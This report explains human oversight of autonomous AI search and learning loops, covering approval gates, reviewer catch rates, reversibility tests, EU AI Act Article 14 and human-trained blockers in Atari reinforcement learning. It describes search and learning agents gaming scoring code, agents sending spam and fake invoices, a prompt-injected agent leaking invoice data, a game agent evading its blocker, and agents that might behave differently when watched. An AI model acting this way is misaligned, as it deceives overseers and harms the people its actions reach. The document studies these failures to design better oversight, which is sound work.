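# Human oversight of autonomous AI search and learning: where people must decide, what it costs and how well they catch errors

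## What it means to keep a person in an automated search or learning loop

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring it, checking what it produces, and stepping in or overruling it when something goes wrong. For a chatbot that answers one question at a time, this mostly means reading the answer. It is harder to oversee an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal (such as running code, editing files or sending messages) and chooses each step itself. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the same criterion for research systems: the system, not a human, selects the next action.

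Many agents work in a loop, sometimes for days, in which they produce candidates, score them, and use the scores to produce better ones. In a search loop, the scores determine which candidates are kept, and the AI model that writes them doesn't change. In a learning loop, the scores are used to change the model.

### A search loop

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, writes computer programs and improves them by a process that imitates natural selection. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the puzzle of joining 50 dots with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. AlphaEvolve can evolve programs that search for good drawings, rather than adding lines one at a time.

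A person goes first. As Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, describe the set-up, the user supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, a naive starting program, and an evaluation function, which is the code that will score every candidate. AlphaEvolve cannot alter that function. Then the cycle runs without the user:

1. The generator, a large language model, receives some of the better programs so far and writes altered versions of them.
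2. The evaluator runs each new program for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and scores the best drawing it finds: the number of lines, less a penalty for any triangle or four-line loop.
3. Selection keeps the higher-scoring programs. It also has to preserve some variety, or the whole population ends up as copies of one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the balance between score and diversity in more detail.
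4. The update puts the survivors into the pool from which the generator's next prompts draw.

Preparing a problem took Georgiev and colleagues up to a few hours on average. A run can then last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. Bäuerle and colleagues call the run the inner loop and distinguish it from an outer loop, in which the expert sets the aim, reads the results and changes the experiment. The outer loop was also busy in their study, where 11 mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments over three months, or roughly 200 each.

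The user's most consequential decision is the choice of evaluation function, because the search will exploit any gap in it. Georgiev and colleagues saw this when their scoring code checked a condition such as positivity only at sample points. Bäuerle and colleagues report programs that earned a high score by returning a data type the scoring code did not expect. In both cases the fault existed before the run began, and someone watching the score rise would have seen no sign of it.

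### A learning loop

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a higher reward. For example, a language model being trained to repair software might read a bug report and write eight attempted repairs. The model is the generator. The evaluator is a test suite, which gives a reward of 1 to a repair that passes and 0 to one that fails. If two pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it.

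Selection here is a matter of weighting. A common form of the update changes the model's internal numbers, its weights θ, by

Δθ = η · Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability the model gives to attempt yᵢ on problem x, rᵢ is that attempt's reward, r̄ is the average reward, and η sets the size of the step. In words: make the better-than-average attempts more likely next time and the worse ones less likely. The eight repairs then go in the bin, the changed model receives another bug report, and the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times.

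Scoring errors have more lasting effects in a learning loop than in a search loop. After a flawed search, the user can delete the programs, fix the evaluation function and start again with the same language model. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve uses a trained model without changing it, whereas some rival methods adjust the model's weights for the problem at hand. After flawed training, the error is in the weights and affects the model's work on tasks unrelated to the original test suite. The usual remedy is to restore an earlier saved copy, but someone has to notice the error first.

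Reward also limits where this kind of training works. Such training has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In those areas, people often rate or compare outputs instead. Ding and colleagues rank human judgment in the bottom band of signals that can verify a result, along with the opinion of another model. Formal proof checkers rank highest, followed by executable tests and physical measurements.

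### Does the system wait?

"Human in the loop" has a loose meaning and a strict one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the loose one, covering anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. This works for describing a field but doesn't help much in judging a particular oversight arrangement, because it groups someone who labelled images last year with someone who must approve a bank transfer now.

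In the strict sense, a person is in the loop if the system holds an action until that person decides whether it goes ahead. The point where the system waits is called an approval gate. A person is on the loop if the system carries on while they watch and can stop it. People are out of the loop if the system carries on and nobody can stop it in time. This includes cases where someone only reads the logs the next morning, or where someone has a stop button but the action finishes in half a second, before they can press it.

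Whether a person is in the loop has to be judged for each decision, because the answer can differ within one system. AlphaEvolve cannot start until a person supplies an evaluation function, so the mathematician is in the loop for that step but out of it for most of the individual programs that follow.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% by the time they had 750. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. That seems right, though experienced users may also take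 on harder work that needs more correction, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how often users failed to interrupt when they should have. The far end of this shift is what *Agentic Autonomy Levels* calls "management by exception", in which agents work through a queue of tasks and the person steps in only when something fails.

The loose meaning of "human in the loop" can make oversight look stricter than it is. The same Anthropic study estimates that 73% of the actions its customers' agents take through tools have a human in the loop "in some way". An AI model made that estimate from context, and spot checks showed that it sometimes wrongly labeled actions as having a human involved. The figure is therefore an upper limit on human involvement of any kind, not the share of actions for which the agent waited for permission.

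### Three jobs for the same person

Even when the system does wait for a person, that person's role matters. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "in the loop" to three traditions that give the person different jobs. In machine learning, people supply goals, preferences and labels that the system lacks. In aviation, the operator of an automated system is there to prevent harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, a person authorizes a consequential act so that somebody takes responsibility for it.

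A person can help a search a great deal with little effort by supplying information. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that have a certain geometric property. On a grid of q² points, it first found sets that left out only about q log q points. The mathematicians then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, which is far more when q is large, but gave no hint of how. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a number of points of that order, and eventually matched the known result.

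Preventing harm is different because nobody asks the person whether an action is dangerous. They have to notice the danger in a request that looks like all the others. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents erodes the skills needed to do this.

Claude Code's pauses show how easily supplying information to an agent can be mistaken for overseeing it. Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns and used its model to classify why the agent stopped. In 35% of cases, the agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, in 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, in 13% to clarify a vague request, and in 12% to request credentials or access. Only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. A user who answers all of these is in the loop, but mostly as a source of information, and it would be a mistake to count that time as safety work.

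Being responsible for an automated loop is different from being able to intervene in it. A laboratory head who signs off a week of automated experiments on Friday afternoon can answer for them to a regulator, but the signature comes too late to prevent anything that happened on Tuesday. A night-shift monitor may have a working stop button but no authority to decide whether the project should go ahead.

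The person's three jobs, which are providing information, taking responsibility and preventing harm, need separate checks. The information is useful if it improves the results. The check for responsibility is whether the person had enough knowledge, time and authority to refuse. Harm prevention can be measured numerically.

### Counting what a reviewer catches

Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 commands in a day, and 20 of them would do damage. A reviewer stops 15 of the 20, and also stops 49 of the 980 harmless ones. (The figures are invented for the arithmetic.)

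The catch rate is the share of real errors or dangerous actions that the reviewer stops, here 15 out of 20 (75%). The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly stops, here 49 out of 980 (5%). Both rates are needed, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide than either rate alone, because this reviewer made the right call 946 times in 1,000 (94.6%), while someone who approved every request without reading it would score 98%.

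Because danger was rare, most of the reviewer's alarms were false. Of the 64 commands the reviewer stopped, only 15 stops were justified. Reviewers who see that most of their alarms are false may learn to stop raising them.

If a reviewer stops nine of ten dangerous commands in the morning and six of ten in the afternoon, the catch rate has fallen from 90% to 60%. Provided the afternoon's commands were no harder to judge, the drop indicates approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests in a row.

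Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Suppose that four of the five missed commands came with notes from the agent calling them routine clean-up, and the reviewer believed the notes even though the commands themselves, in plain view, deleted a customer database. The bias can affect even the first request of the morning, so shorter shifts might well reduce fatigue but would not reduce it.

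### How long agents now run unattended

All of this would be manageable if agents stopped often. In ordinary use many did, at least at the start of 2026, when Anthropic measured a median turn of about 45 seconds in Claude Code. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Those figures are old now, and the longest turns have since become much longer.

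In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher's direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), published that November, describes a repeat in which 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours and no researcher steered them. That is up to 28,700 agent-hours, or more than three years of continuous work. The agents had a head start, including 47 smaller results that the earlier project had proved. An automated classifier, rather than a person, checked whether each command and file edit was allowed before it ran.

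METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates a task by how long human testers need for it, as Newsroom America explains, so an agent reported to handle "four-hour tasks" may finish them in far less time or far more. Agents can also run unattended for long periods and still fail often. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve inference (running trained models).

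A person cannot close that gap by reviewing everything. A mathematician who spent one minute on each of 20,000 AlphaEvolve programs would need 333 hours, or about eight working weeks, to review a run that took several days. Making the system wait for a person also slows it down. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in agent sessions at Anthropic.

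How much the absence of a person matters depends on what the agents can affect. The Fermat agents had no internet access, and a proof checker examined their work, so a wrong step wasted some computing time. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes the opposite case. The company gave each of seven agents $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible, then let them run for 72 hours. The agents earned nothing and sent 2,797 spam emails. After email providers blocked one agent's messages, it switched to sending invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. (The company voided the invoices at once.) Yet almost every agent spent most of its time idle, one of them for over 40 hours straight. Requiring a person's approval for each invoice could have stopped the billing at the first one, without anyone having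 to watch seven mostly inactive screens for three days.

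## Choosing the points where a person must decide

Anyone who glanced at one of the invoices in Bottleneck Labs' experiment would have seen that nobody had done the work. Few of the actions an AI takes in a long run are that easy to judge. Most are harmless, and some harmful ones look harmless at the time. Going through the loop in order and asking what a refusal at each stage could still prevent helps to show where a person should decide.

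### From the objective to release

The first decision is what objective to set. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a home robot that is rewarded for minimizing visible clutter and might therefore hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Its owner can fix this by rewriting a sentence before training starts, but a trained robot will already have practised hiding things.

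Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested how much early direction matters. They asked an agent to build a benchmark (a set of test problems for other AI agents) and, over ten rounds of revision, make it as hard as possible while keeping it valid. With no human direction, the agent built a benchmark on which Meta's model Muse Spark scored 90 out of 100, too easy to be much use. With a one-sentence brief, for a benchmark about whether authors' replies resolve peer reviewers' criticisms, Muse Spark still scored 84.4. With a detailed specification and a curated list of sources, it scored 43.5. Claude Opus 5, which played no part in the revisions, scored 98.0, 83.1 and 65.9 on the same three benchmarks.

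The gap was much smaller for a second benchmark, on avoiding research ideas already known to fail, where Opus 5 scored 90.7 with the short brief and 84.4 with the detailed one. The comparison is loose, because the undirected agent chose its own subject and ran only once, and the detailed brief came with better source material. Still, it suggests that someone who writes one sentence and gives no further direction lets the agent make most of the decision. Advice during the run also helped. When Li and colleagues split another run after its fifth round, the branch with expert guidance produced a harder benchmark than the branch without it.

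The evaluator turns the objective into a number. While building it, a person can look for ways to score well without meeting the objective, keep some test cases out of the search, and put the scoring code where the agent can't edit it. After the run, the team can rescore the saved candidates with a corrected evaluator, but it can't recover good candidates that the search missed because of faulty scores.

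A person must next decide which permissions and resources the agent gets, including money, passwords, network access and the right to create other agents. Refusing one of these prevents a whole class of accidents. For example, an agent without a payment card can't overspend, whatever its instructions. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing these limits down in advance as a "behavioral envelope" that separate software enforces, so that nobody has to rely on the agent to restrain itself. Withdrawing a permission later won't recover money or data already lost.

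The actions available to an agent can matter more than whether a person approves them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates a fully autonomous agent that can only read as a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, when both are judged by their actions alone. It grades agent actions into twelve classes, and the last, "amplifying", covers creating sub-agents and passing credentials to them. Sub-agents can also do things together that none of them could do alone, so a person has to consider their permissions together.

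Most people picture oversight as a person checking single actions, such as a payment, a deletion or an email. This check is often the last chance to stop the action. People can also block dangerous actions during training, as researchers did with systems learning Atari games. Checking every action is difficult because there are so many to decide on.

When the system selects results, a person can keep a bad candidate from going into use or becoming the parent of the next generation. By then, the computing time has already been used, and any harm the candidate did while running has already happened. Reviewers at this stage often depend on the system's own account of its work, and accounts from AI research systems don't always include how the system got a result.

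An error lasts once an update puts it into the model or its memory. Before the update, a person can throw away a bad batch of training data. Afterwards, restoring an earlier copy of the model also discards anything useful it has learned since. Changes to memory need the same care as changes to weights. If an agent saves a note that a certain safety test "always fails and can be skipped", every later session may read it and skip the test.

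Release is the last point at which a person can keep the product from outsiders, because nobody can take back a model they have downloaded or a paper they have read. The person who decides on release also has to deal with any mistakes left from earlier steps, and usually sees only the finished product.

### Why an early error multiplies

Suppose one program in 1,000 has found a loophole in the scoring code, and its inflated score earns it twice as many descendants per cycle as an honest program. (The figures are invented.) If pₜ is the share of programs that use the loophole after t cycles, and w is their advantage, then

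pₜ / (1 − pₜ) = wᵗ · p₀ / (1 − p₀)

With w = 2 and p₀ = 0.001, loophole programs make up 3% of the population after five cycles, 51% after ten and 99.9% after twenty. If each cycle produces 1,000 programs, about 10,500 of the 20,000 produced over twenty cycles use the loophole. Correcting the scoring code once before the run would prevent all of them, while a reviewer checking the programs one by one would have to reject 10,500.

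A reviewer who caught the first loophole program would protect the other programs, at least for a while. But that program is one among 1,000, and the language model can find the same trick again in the next cycle because the evaluator still rewards it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes this kind of takeover and an automated defence against it. A separate agent session inspects every candidate that passes the evaluator, and the system bars those suspected of cheating from becoming parents.

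A mistaken objective spreads in the same way and is harder to find, since the scoring code may work perfectly but measure the wrong thing. Agents that don't score their results have a similar problem. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that if an agent makes an unverified assumption at step two, later steps build on it. The agent usually leaves no record of the assumption.

Deciding early has limits. Even a flawless evaluator would not stop an agent from deleting a customer database, because that harm is unrelated to the score. People also miss loopholes in advance, as the mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve did when their scoring code checked a condition only at sample points. So it makes sense to review the evaluator before the run and again after a short trial, when the top-scoring candidates show what the code rewards.

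### Five tests for requiring a human decision

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". But *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three demanding conditions for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the party undoing the action must already be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change.

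Deleting a public message fails the third condition, since its readers still know what it said. Restoring a saved file can satisfy all three conditions and still erase a colleague's work, if the colleague edited the file after the agent did. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem with a database, where removing a table the agent had created also deleted a row added later and left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent changed it.

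Sorting actions by reversibility takes judgment. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use, placing 333 in the lowest of five classes, which covers reading, and 115 in the highest, which includes anything that discloses information to outsiders. When one of them reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were stricter. Their classifier puts any tool it doesn't recognize in the highest class, which seems the right default.

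Reversibility is also separate from severity. If an agent takes a hospital's booking system offline for an hour, a technician can reverse the action, but patients may suffer in the meantime. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore classifies actions by both reversibility and impact. The system blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through, and sends the rest to a person.

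**Does the action reach outside the test environment?** A team can reset an isolated environment, but it can't undo an email sent to a customer. If the team applied this criterion literally, a person would have to approve far too many actions, including every web page an agent opens. But exempting web pages is risky, because a request for a page can carry stolen data in its address.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule based on what the agent has already done. Once an agent has read data, any action that could send data out needs approval, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs, including 29 in which they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. The rule would have required approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 under a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it raised the number of approval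 requests from 1,895 to 1,904. All 11 additional attacks were flagged because the rule treated web pages as a possible leak. Nobody answered the approval requests, so the replay did not test whether a person would have refused them.

**Is there an independent automatic check?** A person adds little to a proof checker's verdict on whether a proof is valid. The check must be independent of the agent, so a test suite that the agent can edit doesn't count. The lack of an automatic check doesn't by itself justify a human one, because someone who can't follow a 3,000-line program won't make it safer by approving it.

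**Does the decision need information that only people have?** An agent may have no way of knowing that a client asked not to be named, or that a budget belongs to another department, and a better classifier wouldn't help. It is often easiest to supply such facts before the run starts. If some are still missing, the agent needs a way to ask for them, and it is better to treat this as a question than as a request for approval.

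**Is the danger visible at the moment of decision?** People tend to skip this test, which rules out many gates that the other tests would support. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the file name is ordinary, and nothing in the request reveals that the file contains raw invoice rows.

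Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's rules. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the forbidden requests. The rate fell to 43% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 33% when it also included the user's original rule and a full log of events. A display that combined these facts into a statement of the consequence lowered the rate to 24%, though the improvement over the prompt with the log could be due to chance. With this display, the median decision time roughly doubled, from 16 to 33 seconds, and people approved 86% of legitimate requests instead of 92%. Error rates in a real job could well be higher, because half the requests in this study were forbidden.

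Even with the best display, people let through about a quarter of the forbidden requests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that people cannot approve each action when the time available for a decision is shorter than a competent person needs to review it, which leaves a choice between letting the system act without approval and not automating the action.

Designers have reason to require a decision before an action happens when it can't be undone or has effects outside the system. They have reason to give that decision to a person when there is no automatic check or when only people have the relevant information. If that person can't see the danger, the designers should change what the person is shown, move the decision to an earlier stage, or remove the AI's permission to take the action.

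### Relaxing approvals as an agent proves reliable

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The last of that report's ten principles is human oversight. Because people can't approve every action in a long chain, the report recommends that they make structured decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Its oversight methods include approval before an action, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight.

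The principle also allows approval requirements to relax as an agent demonstrates reliability. Developers should use performance data to decide when to relax them, and should not fix the level of autonomy permanently. Organizations that deploy agents choose the mix of oversight methods. If an agent delegates to other agents, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for overseeing the whole chain.

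The companion report also cites a Singapore government framework with four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries set by the user. The five tests above sort actions by type, so outlier behaviour is a useful addition. Reading one file is harmless, but an agent that suddenly reads 40,000 should have to stop.

The principle doesn't specify how much reliability is enough, but statistics gives a rough minimum for the number of requests needed to show a given level. If an agent has made n requests of one kind and none was bad, the true rate of bad requests is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. It takes about 300 clean requests to show a rate under 1%, and about 30,000 to show a rate under one in 10,000.

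That assumes the reviewer would have noticed any bad request. If reviewers catch only 45% of bad requests, as the volunteers with the conventional prompt did, about 670 apparently clean requests are needed to support the 1% figure. The record also has to come from the same kind of action and the same model, so 300 good code edits are no evidence about payments, and the count should restart from zero with each new version of the model.

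A deeper objection is that an agent may work exactly as engineered and still pursue the wrong goal. It might behave well while people are checking and change when they stop, so a good record is a weak reason to remove the gate for actions that nobody can undo. The companion report leaves this objection outside its scope.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The Singapore principle is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty, but only for systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the version of 27 July 2026, providers must build and supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

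- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action or set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. A person on the loop with a working stop button could satisfy much of it. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can do it at each decision point. That is a fair criticism of Article 14, although a regulator could test its requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system.

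Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But the two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, so many of the most likely users can be exempt.

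The Act has two research exemptions, both in Article 2, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The first covers AI systems and models built and used only for scientific research. The second covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. Any other AI system that researchers use in their work remains subject to the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25*.

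It is less clear whether the Act applies when a company uses an AI system only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls this an open question but argues that the Act generally does apply, because its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". On that reading, a company that improves a hiring model overnight might be exempt during development but would lose the exemption when its own recruiters start using the model.

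Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

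### An example: an agent that works overnight

In an invented example, a software company leaves an agent running from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. to raise the score of the company's customer-service model on 1,000 test questions. The agent can rent computing power, edit the team's shared code, and publish models on the company's public page.

Before going home, the team lead spends an hour on the early decisions. The lead adds a condition that answers must not get slower, hides 200 of the questions from the agent, puts the scoring code where the agent can't change it, and caps the night's spending at $400. The agent then takes or requests 600 actions, which the lead has sorted as follows:

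| Treatment | Actions | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Reading code; training and testing models in an isolated environment | 540 | The team can wipe the environment, and no outsider sees it |
| Logged | Renting computing power under the cap; creating sub-agents with the same limits | 45 | The money is gone, but the cap limits the loss |
| Batched | Edits to shared code; notes saved for later nights; the next night's starting model | 13 | Nothing takes effect until the lead reviews the batch at 8 a.m. |
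| Held for approval | Spending above the cap; publishing a model | 2 | Nobody can undo a publication, and the lead knows what else the money is for |

The morning review takes 82 minutes, at four minutes for each batched item and 15 for each held request. Approving all 600 actions would have taken the lead five and a half hours in the middle of the night, at the 33 seconds per action that people took with Hossain and colleagues' best display.

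Batching works for the code because the agent edits a separate copy. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate so that a person can review them together before they become permanent. If the agent edited the shared code directly, colleagues who started early would be building on its changes, and a simple rollback would delete their work.

The lead also adds what *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) calls an escalation trigger, which halts the agent and asks for a person when a risk signal appears. Here, the agent is halted if it tries to open the hidden questions or spends more than $100 in ten minutes.

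In the morning, the new model's score has risen from 81 to 88 on the questions the agent could see, but only from 80 to 81 on the hidden ones, so most of the improvement is specific to the visible questions. The lead rejects the model as the next night's starting point, because every later night's work would build on it.

At 3 a.m. the agent copied real customer messages into a log to study the model's mistakes, and at 5 a.m. it packed that log with the documentation. Its permissions allowed both steps. Its request to publish the "model and documentation" looks routine, so the lead can catch the problem only if the request lists the package's contents. If it does, the lead refuses because the customers never agreed to have their messages published.

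After a month or so, the agent might have made 300 code edits without a bad one. The lead could then reasonably move small edits from batched to logged, provided the reviews were careful enough to have caught one. Publishing should stay behind the gate because it happens too rarely to build much of a record and a single mistake could expose every customer in the log.

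## Supervising a system while it searches or learns: how many human hours it takes

The overnight agent in that example took or requested 600 actions, few enough for one person to sort in advance. A program learning a video game can take 100 million. Early in training it tries almost everything, because in reinforcement learning a program learns that an action is bad by taking it. Bad actions are harmless in a game, but they can cause harm when the program controls a robot that works next to people.

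Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could watch a learning system for a few hours and then hand the job to a classifier trained on that person's decisions. The games and agents are primitive by today's standards, but the paper's estimate of the human hours needed still shows why watching every step doesn't work for large training runs.

### From a person to a blocker

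Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophe as any action that the overseer finds unacceptable under all circumstances, even at the start of training. A learner driver may go too slowly, for example, but may not hit a pedestrian. Their scheme has five steps:

1. The game runs slowly enough for a person to follow. On every frame, the agent proposes an action, and the person sees it before the game receives it.
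2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person sends a safe one instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its usual reward.
3. The software records each frame, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. This phase lasts about 4.5 hours.
4. The researchers train an image classifier, called the blocker, to imitate those decisions. They set its threshold so that it misses as few catastrophes as possible, and accept more false alarms in return.
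5. The blocker takes over, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The blocker stays in place for as long as the agent runs.

A person is strictly in the loop for the first 4.5 hours and is not needed afterwards. Two of the researchers did the watching. They picked catastrophes that an overseer can avert at the last moment, so the job took no skill at the game. This left out harder cases, such as a point in Pong that the agent loses because of a mistake hundreds of frames earlier.

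| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle into a zone at the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the agent's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 with no oversight |

With no oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, agents still learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well. The Pong blocker also worked on agents that had played no part in its training, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, so one person's 4.5 hours could protect a series of experiments.

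### Why penalties were not enough

Saunders and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to avoid catastrophes from penalties alone, which would be simpler than blocking. After the human phase, they kept the penalties but removed the blocking. In Pong, they made the penalty larger than anything the agent could gain by playing on. Catastrophes became rare, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

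In Pong, the agent kept attempting catastrophes because it forgot what it had learned about avoiding them. An agent that avoids a danger stops getting examples of it, and later updates to its network can overwrite what it learned. To check this, the researchers counted how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophe with the blocker in place. While the agent was still learning and its choices included some randomness, it made 0.012 attempts per game. Without the randomness, the rate rose to 0.079. When they switched off learning, the rate fell to 0.003 with randomness and to zero without it. In the agent that kept learning, the probability of choosing a catastrophic action still swung between one in a billion and 0.3 long after it had mastered the game.

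This strengthens the case for restarting the count of clean requests whenever a model changes. A system that learns continuously keeps changing, so its good record last week is weak evidence that it will perform well this week.

### The agent that found a gap in the blocker

Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain points by losing a life at the right moment, which let it repeat part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. The first version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The blocker presumably missed the new method because the corner looked unlike the rest of its training data.

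The researchers then went back through the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Such a large improvement for so little work makes it worth setting aside time in similar schemes to check labels as well as produce them.

The episode also shows that a blocker's accuracy on saved examples can be misleading, because those examples come from the agent's past behaviour and the reward pushes the agent towards behaviour the blocker fails to recognize.

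### The cost formula

The human time is the number of observations that the person must judge, multiplied by the time each one takes. Most observations are harmless, but the blocker also needs enough examples of catastrophes to learn from. If it needs N of them, and one turns up in every ρ observations on average, the person has to judge ρ × N observations in total. With t seconds for each, the cost is

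C = t × ρ × N

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and 120 catastrophes were enough:

0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The agent later learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. Suppose that the researchers had started with an agent this careful, perhaps because it had trained on a similar game:

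0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 111 days

Training the blocker to keep a paddle out of one part of the screen would take one person 111 days working around the clock, or 67 weeks at 40 hours a week.

A safer learner therefore takes more human hours to supervise. If p is the probability that an observation is catastrophic, then ρ = 1/p, and each tenfold drop in p multiplies the hours by ten. Even a careful agent still needs a blocker, because at one catastrophic attempt per 100,000 observations, it would make about 1,000 attempts in a run of 100 million observations.

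The formula also assumes that the overseer notices every catastrophe. With a catch rate of 90%, the Pong overseer would need 4.9 hours instead of 4.4, and about 13 catastrophes would enter the training data labelled as safe. A catch rate that high is plausible when a catastrophe occurs every 133 seconds, as in the experiment. With the careful agent, the overseer would wait 22 hours between catastrophes and would be very unlikely to still be paying attention.

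Some environments require many hours of human oversight even when the agent is reckless. In another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing that many frames would take a person at least a year.

### Making danger more frequent, or watching less

Of the three factors, t can be reduced the least. Saunders and colleagues put its lower limit at about 0.1 seconds, so reducing it could cut human time on Pong by at most a factor of eight. N depends on how varied the catastrophes are and how efficiently the classifier learns. Changing ρ saves by far the most time, and a designer can do this by choosing what the agent encounters.

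In Space Invaders, the overseer's blocking made ρ worse. After a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed at the far left of the screen and never went near the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that collecting examples from all three would take 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

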